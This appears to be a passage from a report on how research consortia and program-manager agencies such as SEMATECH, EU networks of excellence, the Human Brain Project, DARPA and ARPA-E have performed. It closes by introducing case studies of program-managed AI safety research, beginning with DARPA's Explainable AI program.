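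Economic theory suggests two reasons why some consortia might do better than others. Members gain more if they can use one another's discoveries (knowledge spillovers). They gain less if they sell competing products, because a discovery that cuts everyone's costs also pushes down prices, so the benefit goes to customers. Rivals who expect this will put less effort into the joint work.

Branstetter and Sakakibara couldn't observe spillovers directly, so they measured how similar the members' expertise was. For two companies with patent counts F₁ and F₂ across a list of technical fields, the similarity is

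T = F₁·F₂ / √((F₁·F₁)(F₂·F₂)),

where the dot means multiplying the two companies' counts in each field and adding up the results. Suppose one company has 30 patents in lasers and 40 in displays. A second, with 40 in lasers and 30 in displays, scores 0.96 against the first. A third, with 30 in lasers and 40 in batteries, scores 0.36. The average within the Japanese consortia was 0.47. For rivalry, the study counted how often two members sold products in the same market.

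Most companies joined several consortia, so the study could compare the same company's results in different ones. Its estimates imply that a consortium had about 14% more growth in US patents if its members were one standard deviation more similar in expertise, and about 8% less if they were one standard deviation closer in their products. The finding on expertise held up in every version of the analysis. The evidence on product rivalry is much weaker, because that finding often lost statistical significance and it changed direction in a smaller sample.

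Consortia that did more basic research also did better. In a survey, research managers rated the "basicness" of their projects on a five-point scale, and a rating half a point higher was associated with roughly 30–35% more growth in patents. This fits the theory, since rivals have less to lose from sharing knowledge that is years away from a product. However, the managers gave these ratings when their projects had finished or nearly finished, so their view of the outcome may have influenced their ratings. Centralising more of a consortium's work, for example in a joint laboratory, made no clear difference.

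A consortium's budget seemed to matter surprisingly little. In the company-level comparisons, doubling it was associated with at most about 2% more patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its budget, but they note that poor data could produce the same result. They had to assume that members split each budget equally, and they knew from interviews that companies often ran private research alongside a joint project when they saw commercial potential in it.

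### SEMATECH and its members' research budgets

Japan's consortia partly inspired SEMATECH, which 14 American chipmakers founded in 1987 to improve how they made chips. The US Department of Defense paid about half of SEMATECH's annual budget of roughly $200 million. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical employees, who spent between 6 and 30 months at its site in Austin, Texas.

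Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether membership in the consortium led companies to spend more or less on research. The consortium might commit members to research that benefits them all no matter who pays, and that each would otherwise leave to the others, in which case total spending should rise. Or it might let members share work that each would otherwise do separately, such as testing the same new machine, in which case total spending should fall.

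Their model of sharing is

RE = RI + (1 + λ)θRS.

RE is the research a company effectively has, RI is what it spends on its own research, and RS is members' total payments to the consortium. The government adds λ dollars for each dollar members pay, and θ is how much of its own research spending a company can replace with one consortium dollar. With 14 similar members and a government that matches their payments, the consortium has 28 times what each member pays. If a member pays 1% of its sales to SEMATECH and each consortium dollar replaces just 9 cents of its own research, it can cut that research by about 2.5% of sales. Its total spending then falls by about 1.5% of sales, while its effective research stays the same.

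Irwin and Klenow found a fall of about that size. They compared members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each company's usual research spending, its age and industry-wide changes. Membership reduced research spending by 1.0% to 1.8% of sales. In 1991, the reduction was about $300 million, or 9% of the research spending of all the companies in the sample.

SEMATECH members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while other companies' spending rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. The "cut" in members' spending is relative to what they would have spent if they had followed the industry's trend. If some other companies increased their research because they feared falling behind SEMATECH's members, the comparison would exaggerate the cut.

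The estimate is also fragile. The data included only 6 of the 14 members, and Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found that 12 of the 71 companies in the sample didn't make or design chips at all. When they reran one of the published calculations, the effect shrank from −1.0% of sales to almost zero, although the version that gave larger companies more weight stayed at −1.5%. After they added more companies and five more years of data, the results still varied considerably by method. The evidence supports little more than their conclusion that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

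### How lower spending and good returns can both be true

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, estimated the return to member companies from a sample of SEMATECH's completed projects. They concluded that the consortium had advanced important technologies that would not have made economic sense outside a collaboration.

This is compatible with Irwin and Klenow's finding that research spending fell, because a consortium can cut duplicated work while also funding projects that no member would have attempted alone. Lower spending is a problem only if it buys less research. If members together dropped $400 million of duplicated work and put $100 million into new joint projects, their research spending would fall by $300 million and they would still have technology they otherwise wouldn't.

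Sharing can even increase spending. Flamm and Wang describe two companies that must complete the same preliminary work before either can start its own project. Suppose the preliminary work costs $60 million, each company's own project costs another $20 million, and each project would earn $70 million. Alone, a company would spend $80 million to earn $70 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $50 million to earn $70 million, and their combined research spending rises from zero to $100 million. A rise or fall in spending is therefore weak evidence of whether a consortium was worthwhile. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) found in *Japanese Research Consortia* that companies in Japan that joined consortia often spent more on research and also got more out of it.

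Link and colleagues' evidence is limited because they studied selected projects and measured the return to members, not to the public. Members also had an interest in the consortium's reputation. Intel, a member that paid about $17 million a year, reportedly believed that the consortium had saved it $200–300 million by improving its manufacturing. Irwin and Klenow found that members became more profitable than other chip companies, but couldn't tell whether they became more productive, because productivity varied too much from year to year.

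The best evidence that members found SEMATECH useful is that they kept paying for it. Federal funding ended in 1996, and according to Flamm and Wang, members then contributed more than before. But LSI Logic, Micron and Harris had left by early 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had stopped developing manufacturing processes and was giving cash to equipment makers instead. Smaller companies that never joined said they couldn't afford the fees or spare their best engineers for a year.

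Outsiders may have benefited too. Flamm and Wang describe John Horrigan's study of share prices, which found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the value of members that both made chips and built computers or other systems with them. The announcements did little for members that only made chips, but Horrigan found some sign that they helped companies outside the consortium. If so, members' willingness to pay understates what the research was worth.

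### Europe's networks of excellence

SEMATECH's members collaborated to improve manufacturing. The European Union has also funded integration as a goal in itself. Its research program for 2002–06 introduced "networks of excellence", which were supposed to overcome the fragmentation of European science by permanently merging the research activities of many institutions. It also introduced "integrated projects", in which similar numbers of partners worked toward a defined scientific or technical goal.

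| | Networks of excellence | Integrated projects |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lasting integration of the partners' research | A defined research goal |
| Number funded | 167 | Almost 700 |
| Average number of partners | 30 | 25 |
| Average EU contribution | €7m | €9.5m |
| EU contribution per partner | About €230,000 | About €380,000 |

According to the European Court of Auditors' *'Networks of Excellence' and 'Integrated Projects' in Community research policy* (2009), durable integration would require partners to commit a significant share of their resources and the network to have real control over how to use them. The senior scientists named in the plan would have to take part, and the network would have to be moving towards joint research that could continue without EU money.

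None of the eight networks the auditors visited had made its joint work self-sustaining. Most partners had committed only a small part of their research capacity. They wouldn't let the network's governing bodies decide how to use it, and in most cases the leading scientists didn't get involved. One network in information technology had shared knowledge, organised conferences, started a school and built a web portal it called a "Virtual Centre of Excellence". The partners the auditors interviewed said they couldn't keep up these activities once the funding stopped.

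In the auditors' survey, 92% of participants and all of the coordinators were nevertheless satisfied with how their network promoted good research collaboration. These answers are probably sincere, but they don't measure integration, because people can enjoy working together, exchange students and learn from one another while their institutions carry on as before.

The European Commission, which ran the program, disputed part of the verdict, replying that several networks had become self-sustaining and that it might be too early to judge the rest. It also cited independent reviewers, who had found full integration in 59 of the 101 networks they assessed. But those networks still had EU money when they were reviewed, while the auditors were assessing whether networks would survive without it. The Commission's own expert group had concluded in 2008 that only a minority of networks were moving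 convincingly towards independence. Eight networks are too few to show that all 167 failed, but the expert group's finding makes it unlikely that the auditors happened to visit the bad ones.

### Why the money didn't integrate the partners

The average network grant, spread over five years, came to less than €50,000 a year for each partner, which is probably less than the full cost of employing one researcher. A university department might attend workshops for that sum, but it won't give up control of its laboratories or drop a research program because a partner in another country does the same work better. The partners had also been competitors, the budgets and legal structures of public research centres made merging difficult, and companies worried about their intellectual property.

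More partners also mean more relationships to manage. A group of 5 partners has 10 possible pairs, while a group of 30 has 435. The NSF surveys had already linked extra universities to worse coordination, and most of those projects were far smaller than a 30-partner consortium. The later EU program reduced the average to slightly under 20 partners, which still leaves about 190 pairs.

Some networks undermined integration by holding internal calls for proposals and funding individual research projects, which made them small grant agencies for their own members. Many members also misunderstood the network's purpose. Only 53% of participants said they had definitely understood the difference between a network and an integrated project when they applied, compared with 86% of coordinators.

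The grants also lasted five years at most, which the European Court of Auditors considered unrealistic in fields where institutions could integrate only gradually. Five of the eight networks had their terms cut further during negotiations. Longer grants might have helped, but they wouldn't have given the networks control over their partners' staff and equipment.

The integrated projects did better by their own standard. The auditors found that those they examined had generally achieved their research goals. One project, which cost over €25 million, developed packaging from renewable materials. It brought together producers of the raw material, manufacturers of the final product, and public and private researchers from several disciplines. Each partner could see why the others were needed because the packaging depended on all of them, whereas the partners in a network had no such product to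 build.

This comparison is imperfect because integrated projects had more money per partner and were held to an easier standard, since they weren't expected to outlive their funding. But the small sums per partner were evidently enough to get a piece of joint research done, though not enough to make institutions reorganise.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission launched the Human Brain Project, a much larger attempt to organise a field around one goal. Its best-known aim was to simulate an entire human brain on a computer. The project had a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years and eventually included more than a hundred institutions. The neuroscientist Henry Markram led it from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL).

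Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. In July 2014, after the project's leaders removed cognitive neuroscience from the core of their plans, more than 150 researchers sent the Commission an open letter, and hundreds more soon signed it. They called the project too narrow, asked for an independent review of its science and management, and said they would boycott it if the Commission didn't act.

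The project set up a mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of Germany's Jülich research centre. In its March 2015 report, the committee agreed with much of the criticism. Markram and EPFL had roles at several levels of the organisation, so the same people could make decisions, carry them out and supervise the bodies meant to advise on them. The committee also thought the project had raised unrealistic expectations about simulation. It recommended spreading the leadership across institutions and bringing cognitive neuroscience back into the project.

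The partners replaced the three-person executive committee Markram had led, and the project shifted from simulating the brain towards producing tools and data that other neuroscientists could use. It ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a human brain. Naddaf (2023), in a *Nature* review called *Europe spent €600 million to recreate the human brain in a computer*, credits it with detailed three-dimensional maps of brain regions and with EBRAINS, a shared platform for data, models and computing. One project member told her that its scientific results were fragmented.

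The project had the central direction that the networks of excellence lacked, but its direction was at first wrong, or at least decades early. The earlier example of a manager who names the wrong components showed the same danger. It was worse here because the people who chose the goal also controlled the bodies that might have corrected it, so critics had to go outside the project to be heard. A consortium with outside scientists on an independent board, and a date by which that board could change the goal, might have made the same correction without a public revolt.

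### Shared methods and shared mistakes

Even a well-run consortium may produce less reliable findings if its members all work in the same way. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared about 51,000 published claims about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes with the results of a large set of automated experiments that had tested many of the same effects.

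One study took claims that had appeared more than once and examined how the papers supporting each claim were related. In a centralised community, a few authors contribute to many of the papers and the laboratories use similar methods, whereas in a decentralised one, separate teams reach their results using different methods. Claims from centralised communities were less likely to replicate.

Suppose each of three laboratories has a 20% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. If their errors are independent, all three will report it less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If all three use the same faulty technique, they could all be wrong 20% of the time, and three papers would be no stronger evidence than one. Scientists who share co-authors, methods and beliefs are closer to the second case, and they may also be reluctant to contradict one another.

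This study is indirect evidence about consortia, since it didn't compare funding structures, and scientists can form a centralised community without a shared grant. Fashionable topics may also attract both tight groups and weak claims. Some true claims could have failed the test because the automated experiments used different cells from the original experiments. Still, a consortium deliberately gets researchers to share methods and plans, so it runs the same risk.

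### Conditions for a successful consortium

The more successful consortia worked on something that their members needed but didn't compete over. SEMATECH could not design or sell chips, so it worked on manufacturing equipment, which every member had to buy. The Japanese results for basic research also fit this pattern, as does the packaging project, whose partners supplied one another instead of selling the same thing. AI companies are rivals as well as co-funders of safety research, so they will probably find it easier to share tests and tools than details of how they train their models.

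Members also need to give the consortium some of their staff or control over some decisions. SEMATECH's members sent engineers to work side by side in Austin for months, and their executives told government auditors that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily from person to person. The networks of excellence were meant to achieve a much deeper merger, but each partner stayed in charge of its own people and equipment. Before funding a consortium, a funder could ask each applicant which staff it will transfer and which decisions it will let the consortium make. If the applicants offer neither, separate grants would cost less to run.

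If members can leave a consortium, its leaders have a reason to keep the work useful. SEMATECH's members could withdraw on two years' notice, and some did. Once the subsidy ended, whether members kept paying also became a good test of the work's value to them. This test would undervalue research that mainly benefits outsiders, however, since members might sensibly refuse to pay for something the public needs. Much AI safety research may be of this kind, so its funders would have to look at whether outsiders use the results.

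The hardest condition to meet is the right mix of members. Japanese companies gained more from partners with similar expertise, but similar researchers are more likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Patents wouldn't reveal this problem, because a company can patent an idea that turns out not to work. A consortium could get some of the benefits of both similar and differing expertise by building its tools and datasets jointly and setting aside part of its budget for independent teams to check its main findings using other methods.

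## Evaluations of agencies run by program managers

The program-manager model puts one person in charge, but only of one program and only for a few years. The Human Brain Project also put one person in charge, and its critics needed a public revolt to change its direction. The best-known agency that uses program managers is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US Department of Defense founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. By 2018 DARPA was spending about $3 billion a year on research by outside teams. The Department of Energy's ARPA-E began work in 2009 on roughly a tenth of that budget. Newer agencies based on the model include Britain's ARIA, Germany's SPRIND and ARPA-H, which funds health research in the US.

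DARPA has had more famous successes than ARPA-E, including its early work on the internet, but it has given hardly any outside researchers access to its archives. ARPA-E let researchers study its internal records, so most of the numbers on agencies run by program managers come from energy research.

### How a program runs

ARPA-E and DARPA choose a person to run a program before they choose its topic. ARPA-E hires its program directors for three years, and DARPA hires its program managers for three to five. Both recruit from universities, companies and elsewhere in government. Neither has to follow the usual civil-service hiring rules, so both can hire quickly and pay more.

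The new manager looks for an important problem that other funders neglect, and argues that a few years of funding could bring it much closer to a solution. ARIA calls this argument a program thesis. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that designing a program can take up to half of an ARPA-E program director's term. The director talks to researchers, holds workshops and then pitches the idea inside the agency, where colleagues are supposed to criticize it. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), several former directors thought the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it.

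If the agency's leaders approve the idea, they publish a call for proposals with a technical target. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, give the example of a $35 million program from 2010 that funded ten teams working on batteries for electric cars. The call was for designs that could cut the cost of a battery system to $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical one cost $800 to $1,200. It set targets for cost and energy density but did not specify the chemistry. This gave applicants less freedom than the Air Force's open competitions did, but more than a detailed specification would have.

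Applicants to ARPA-E first send a short concept paper. By the end of 2015, the agency had received 10,227 concept papers and had encouraged 19% of the applicants to write a full proposal. Outside experts score the full proposals, the applicants reply to their comments, and the program director recommends which proposals to fund. About 5% of applicants get through both stages. The head of ARPA-E makes the formal decision but nearly always follows the recommendation. DARPA's managers can skip outside review, and flexible contracts let them give a team millions of dollars almost overnight.

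Before work begins, the team and the director agree on milestones. ARPA-E's teams then report every quarter, and the director rates each project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (has missed a major milestone and may not recover). The director can raise or drop a target, move a deadline, change the budget, suggest new staff or partners, or recommend ending the project.

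Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that these powers work best together. A funder that lets its staff pick unusual projects but can't change them afterwards takes on more risk without a way to limit it. This is plausible, but they note that nobody has tested it for research programs.

### Connecting separate groups

A manager who oversees every project in a program can see how the projects might fit together. Fuchs interviewed DARPA managers for a field study published in 2010 and concluded that they influence technology largely by changing who works with whom. One manager told Fuchs, "You get communities together that don't naturally talk." Managers talk to military officers about military needs and to scientists about what might be possible, and they fly in groups of scientists to brainstorm. They then fund several laboratories to work on related themes, including rivals and groups that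 have never worked together. DARPA's teams present their work to one another every quarter, so they can learn of a problem in another team's work while there is still time to adjust.

The glue grants and the networks of excellence also paid for researchers to meet, but the people who ran them had little control over the members' own research. A DARPA manager controls both the meetings and the research money, and can pay a laboratory to change its plans when another team needs something different.

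Fuchs's evidence comes largely from interviews, and managers have reason to think well of their own role. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues also describe a 2015 study in which Colatat used records of inventions at MIT and found that researchers funded by DARPA were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. This supports Fuchs's account, but DARPA may choose people who are already open to new partners, and a new partnership doesn't necessarily produce an integrated result.

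ARPA-E's data can't answer the question because ARPA-E differs from DARPA in the features that matter most for integration. The table is based on the National Academies' 2017 comparison of the two agencies.

| | DARPA | ARPA-E |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $3 billion | About $280 million |
| Program managers | Nearly 100 | About 15 |
| Outside reviewers | Not used | Used for advice |
| Builds new research communities | A deliberate strategy | Unclear, with only anecdotal evidence |
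| Funds all the technologies a goal requires | Yes | No, because the budget is too small |
| Main customer | The military and its contractors | None |

ARPA-E's results are better evidence about discretion and active management than about integration. Its projects with several partner organisations were more likely to produce a paper or patent or to attract further funding, but this may be because strong projects find partners more easily.

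### Choosing against the reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015 for programs with a specific topic. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. To measure how far program directors departed from those scores, Goldstein and Kearney identified which proposals would have won if each program had funded the same number but chosen those with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded under that rule, and Goldstein and Kearney call these projects "promoted".

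Scores still had some influence. One extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 percentage points if the directors had selected by ranking alone. If scores had made no difference, about 69% of the funded projects would have been promoted ones.

Directors also favoured proposals that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that a proposal scoring 1, 3 and 5 is about 27 percentage points more likely to win than one scoring 3, 3 and 3, although the averages are the same. The highest score accounts for nearly all of the difference. The directors seem to have wanted at least one enthusiastic reviewer and not to have minded a hostile one. When Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, the general preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the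 preference for a high top score became stronger.

Programs looking for unusual ideas have good reasons to select this way. The National Academies cite a randomised study in which reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. But they also cite evidence that scores are informative. Among funded NIH grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers.

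Promoted projects did about as well as the others on early measures such as papers, patent applications and private investment. But the study included only 165 projects, about three-quarters of which produced at least one such result, so it could miss a real difference of 10 percentage points between the two groups. It also covers too short a period to show whether promoted projects produce more of the rare large successes that would justify the risk.

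A more basic problem is that this comparison includes only funded projects. Testing whether discretion helps would require knowing how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have turned out, and most of those projects were never carried out. The National Academies overstated the findings when they described "strong and consistent evidence" that ARPA-E's choices could do at least as well as selection with less discretion. The data show that directors can overrule reviewers without an obvious fall in early output.

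### Changing and ending projects

ARPA-E's managers change projects often but seldom end them. At least 45% of the projects the National Academies examined had a milestone added or removed. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database didn't record changes to an existing milestone's target or date. On average, managers added $0.2 million and half a year to a project.

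ARPA-E ended 25 projects early. The National Academies give the total number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the termination rate was between 6% and 11%. The rate can be higher in a single program. Within two years, ARPA-E cancelled 2 of the 14 projects in SWITCHES, a program on new materials for power electronics.

The quarterly ratings suggest that an automatic rule for ending projects would be a mistake. A project rated red had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row. The 34% probably overstates the chance of recovery among all failing projects, since a project that the agency has just ended can't receive another rating. Still, a rule that stopped every project after two red quarters would have ended some that went on to finish.

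*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or funding was cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. This suggests that the directors mostly cut the right projects, since the smaller size alone can't explain the difference. But a team that loses part of its budget halfway through may have to abandon work it has started, so the cut itself may explain part of the difference.

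Changes of director seem to do less harm than one might expect. About 70% of projects had at least one, and those projects were no more likely than the others to end early or finish with a red rating. They were more likely to file for a patent, but this may only be because some of them ran longer. The analysis adjusted for a project's planned length, and projects that the agency extended had more time both to change directors and to file a patent.

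### Papers, patents and private money

In an analysis for the National Academies, Anna Goldstein compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other parts of the Department of Energy: the Office of Science, which supports basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which supports applied research. Her comparison leaves out projects led by national laboratories.

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
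|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Money awarded per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

After Goldstein adjusted for award size, award length and other differences, ARPA-E no longer led the Office of Science in papers, but it still led EERE in both papers and patents. According to Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) also found that an ARPA-E award was more likely to lead to both a paper and a patent. ARPA-E's teams therefore don't seem to have given up scientific discovery to produce inventions, though neither papers nor patents are evidence of integration.

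The three offices also fund different kinds of work. EERE funds work on established technologies, including large demonstrations, which are expensive and may yield few patents under any kind of management. The comparison shows that ARPA-E has found a productive place between basic and applied research, but it provides little evidence of how much the program directors contributed.

Early counts also understate the results, because ARPA-E's projects took four years on average to yield a patent. Hiar (2026), in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, reports that the agency has spent more than $4.2 billion since 2009 on over 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 new companies. Grist reports more than 1,400 patents and over $20 billion in further funding. These figures imply about one patent per $3 million spent, compared with one per $8.2 million in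 the earlier analysis, although the two counts may not use the same methods.

Evidence on business success is mixed. ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017), from a US technology policy think tank, found that companies with ARPA-E funding raised more private capital than other clean-energy startups and were especially likely to be among the top 10% of fundraisers. A 2020 study in *Nature Energy* compared 25 startups from ARPA-E's first cohort with 1,262 others. The funded startups patented more, and their business outcomes were better than those of rejected applicants but not clearly better than those of other clean-energy startups.

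The study included only 25 funded companies, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. If a quarter of ordinary startups succeed, the margin of error for a group that small is about 17 percentage points. According to Physics Today, ARPA-E also objected that the study left out startups that came from university research the agency had sponsored. This objection has some merit, since the National Academies identified 20 companies that formed after ARPA-E funding, and all of them came from universities. Goldstein replied to critics of the agency that its high-risk projects had not done worse than safer ones, a more modest claim than ITIF's.

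A second National Academies evaluation, published in August 2026, drew on many more years of results. Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, reports that companies selected for an award later had more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants. Grist adds that around 40% of grants had a "crowding in" effect, in which other companies tried to copy a technology after a startup showed it could work. Crowding in is better evidence of useful results than a patent count. But those companies might have entered the field even without ARPA-E's funding, because batteries were getting cheaper or demand was growing.

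### Why the model's effect is hard to measure

The directors' discretion makes ARPA-E harder to evaluate, because the agency has no score cutoff like the one Howell and colleagues used at the Air Force. A director who rejects a high-scoring proposal presumably has a reason, and that reason may predict how well the company would do whether or not it received an award.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues emphasise a different obstacle, which is that these agencies aim for rare breakthroughs that may take decades to affect an industry, while evaluators usually have to report within a few years. The National Academies give the example of data storage. Magnetic tape improved slowly for decades and seemed to have levelled off by the mid-1980s, but by the mid-1990s it stored more information per dollar than printed paper. Punch cards also improved for a while but never caught up with paper. Early on,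 an evaluator would have struggled to tell which technology would overtake paper, and so would a program manager deciding whether to end a project.

The evidence also comes from a small group of connected researchers. Goldstein and Kearney's research began as consulting work for the 2017 assessment, and Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee that wrote it. Their papers and the assessment rely heavily on the same records, so they aren't independent confirmations. Kearney now works for an investment firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E funding. ARPA-E paid for the 2026 evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members. Outside replication would be valuable, though none of this shows that the findings are wrong.

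Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues suggest better tests, which would vary how long directors serve, how often they review projects, how long projects last and how much money each gets. An agency with about 15 directors and hundreds of projects would learn little from varying the directors' terms, but it could randomly assign some projects to monthly rather than quarterly reviews. Directors could also rank their proposals before making awards and let a lottery decide among those near the bottom of the funding list. This would preserve most of their discretion and create a fair comparison group.

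### Where the model fits

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the model suits research with a practical mission and progress that a manager can measure. The manager of a battery program, for example, can set a target cost per kilowatt-hour and check each team's progress towards it. The researchers doubt the model would suit the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to transform understanding of the human brain, because nobody has a practical way to measure that understanding. Progress in parts of alignment research is similarly hard to measure.

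The technology should also be at an early stage, when it exists but few people have worked on it. Technologies often improve along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. One common form of this curve is

P = L / (1 + e^(−k(E − E₀))),

where P is performance, L is its limit, E is the total effort so far, E₀ is the effort needed to reach half the limit, and k sets how steep the curve is. On this curve, a technology at 5% of its limit gains only about a fifth as much from extra effort as one at 50%. Companies therefore have little reason to work on it, even if it could eventually beat what they sell. A program manager can pay for the slow early stretch, while a technology that is already improving quickly probably doesn't need one.

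The model is also most useful where good ideas have trouble reaching the market. New energy technologies need a lot of capital and must compete with cheap established products from the start. The path is clearer in drug development, where a startup takes a drug through early trials and a larger company then buys the startup, so a promising idea is less likely to stall.

### Famous successes

Much of the enthusiasm for the model comes from DARPA's most famous projects, such as the internet, GPS and stealth technology. Few people remember the programs that failed. For example, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA began in 1983 to develop machine intelligence, fell well short of its goal.

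One success on the scale of the internet may outweigh many failures, as defenders can argue, but it doesn't show that another kind of agency would have produced less with the same money. ARPA-E's data are more useful because they include failed projects as well as successful ones, and they show that the agency is productive but not extraordinary.

DARPA's management has also changed considerably. In the 1960s and 1990s, it mostly chose good people to fund and issued broad calls for proposals. Strict milestones, with termination for teams that missed them, became common under the directors George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, began in the 1960s, before this change. Its program manager, Robert Taylor, chose an assembled team over the defence company Raytheon, partly because he thought the team was a better cultural fit. The internet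 is therefore some evidence for letting a manager choose people, but very little for quarterly milestones.

### Depending on the manager

A program manager takes away some of the freedom that seems to have helped the Hughes investigators explore. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the manager explores instead, by choosing the problem, backing several rival approaches and accepting that some will fail. This should work if the manager is good at spotting opportunities, but a researcher whose best idea lies outside the program has to look elsewhere for funding.

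The agencies limit the damage from a bad manager by having many of them, so a mistaken thesis wastes only one program. An ARPA-E program might cost $30 million, about a tenth of the agency's yearly budget in 2017, and colleagues can criticise it before it starts. Both agencies also accept some ideas that don't fit a current program. DARPA's offices take them at any time, while ARPA-E holds an open call about every three years.

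Short terms free managers from protecting a long career at the agency, but they also weaken accountability. A manager may leave before anyone knows whether the program worked, and its failure needn't affect their next job. The main check is reputation, since many managers hope for senior posts in the same field.

The agency also has to keep finding good people. The 2026 evaluation found that ARPA-E's hiring had shifted towards late-career people and those from national laboratories, and away from people who had worked only in industry. A large majority of its directors had never worked at a startup. The evaluation recommended recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds and rewarding directors for taking risks, which suggests an agency can become more cautious even when it keeps its formal rules.

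### The missing customer

DARPA's projects often have an obvious customer in the US military. ARPA-E's usually don't, so a team can meet every technical milestone and still find that nobody will build the product. The National Academies praised SWITCHES, an ARPA-E program, for having teams work on both materials and the transistors that would be made from them. But hardly any major manufacturers took part, so the program lacked what the Academies called "catchers", companies able to manufacture the technology if it succeeded.

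ARPA-E gives every project a commercial adviser. Young companies, especially those from universities, generally found the advisers useful, while companies that already knew how to sell products did not. The 2017 assessment recommended redesigning the scheme and suggested making full commercial plans optional. Advice alone is also unlikely to achieve much when a three-year project ends long before an energy technology is ready for sale.

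Another public agency can sometimes take over a project's funding. The Department of Energy's fossil fuel office did this for 3 of the 15 projects in an ARPA-E program on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants. But the handovers relied on informal contacts, and a representative of the office described its coordination with ARPA-E as "poor and partial".

ARPA-E has since added a program called SCALEUP, which gives more money to earlier grantees whose technology is closer to market. The Department of Energy (2025) explains that even successful projects often remain too risky for investors. The 2026 evaluation recommended raising SCALEUP's budget from about $40 million to $120 million a year, because energy companies at this stage have few other sources of money.

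Extra funding can't always make up for a lack of demand. Natron Energy, which developed sodium-ion batteries with ARPA-E support, announced plans for a $1.4 billion factory in 2024, failed to find investors for it and closed in 2025. Fervo, which generates electricity from underground heat, had ARPA-E support as early as 2019 and became a public company in 2026. Grist links the difference partly to demand, since interest in electric vehicles had fallen while data centres needed power around the clock.

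Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that a clear mission matters more than a guaranteed buyer. They point out that the military now accounts for only a small share of demand for computer chips and many other technologies it needs, yet DARPA has continued to influence those technologies. However, military officers still tell DARPA's managers what they need, and that advice is valuable even when the military won't be the main buyer. A funder without a customer could get some of the same benefit by asking likely users, before it issues a call for proposals, what result they would adopt and who on their staff would test it.

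## Case studies of program-managed AI safety research

ARPA-E's evaluators could compare hundreds of energy projects. Program managers have run far fewer AI safety programs, so most of the evidence comes from the histories of individual programs. Three are fairly well documented: DARPA's Explainable AI, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, and TrojAI, run by the US intelligence community's research agency. Each divided a problem among separate teams and needed some way to connect their work.

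### Explainable AI

In 2015, when DARPA began planning its Explainable Artificial Intelligence program, neural networks had become much more accurate than older kinds of AI, but even their developers often couldn't tell why a network had made a decision. DARPA wanted to help the people who would have to act on those decisions, such as an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity as suspicious. According to David Gunning and David Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, this required more explainable models, interfaces that presented explanations well, and an understanding of the psychology of explanation. Gunning created the program and managed it until 2019.

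DARPA assumed that more accurate systems were generally harder to explain. Deep neural networks were often the most accurate and the hardest to explain, while simple decision trees were often the least accurate and the easiest to explain. The program was supposed to give developers a range of techniques that balanced accuracy and explainability differently.

Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, one team studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. The developers would test their techniques for 18 months on problems of their own choosing, then spend 30 months on one of two common problems, either data analysis or control of autonomous machines, so that the evaluators could compare their systems. Meanwhile, the psychologists would turn existing theories of explanation into a computational model and check it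 against the developers' results. This model would have been an integrated result, because it needed both a theory from the psychologists and data from the developers.

Neither connection worked as planned. The computational model proved too difficult, so the psychologists instead produced a literature survey and a descriptive account of how explanation works, which helped the other teams design their experiments. The managers also dropped the common problems because they thought they would learn more by trying many approaches on many kinds of task.

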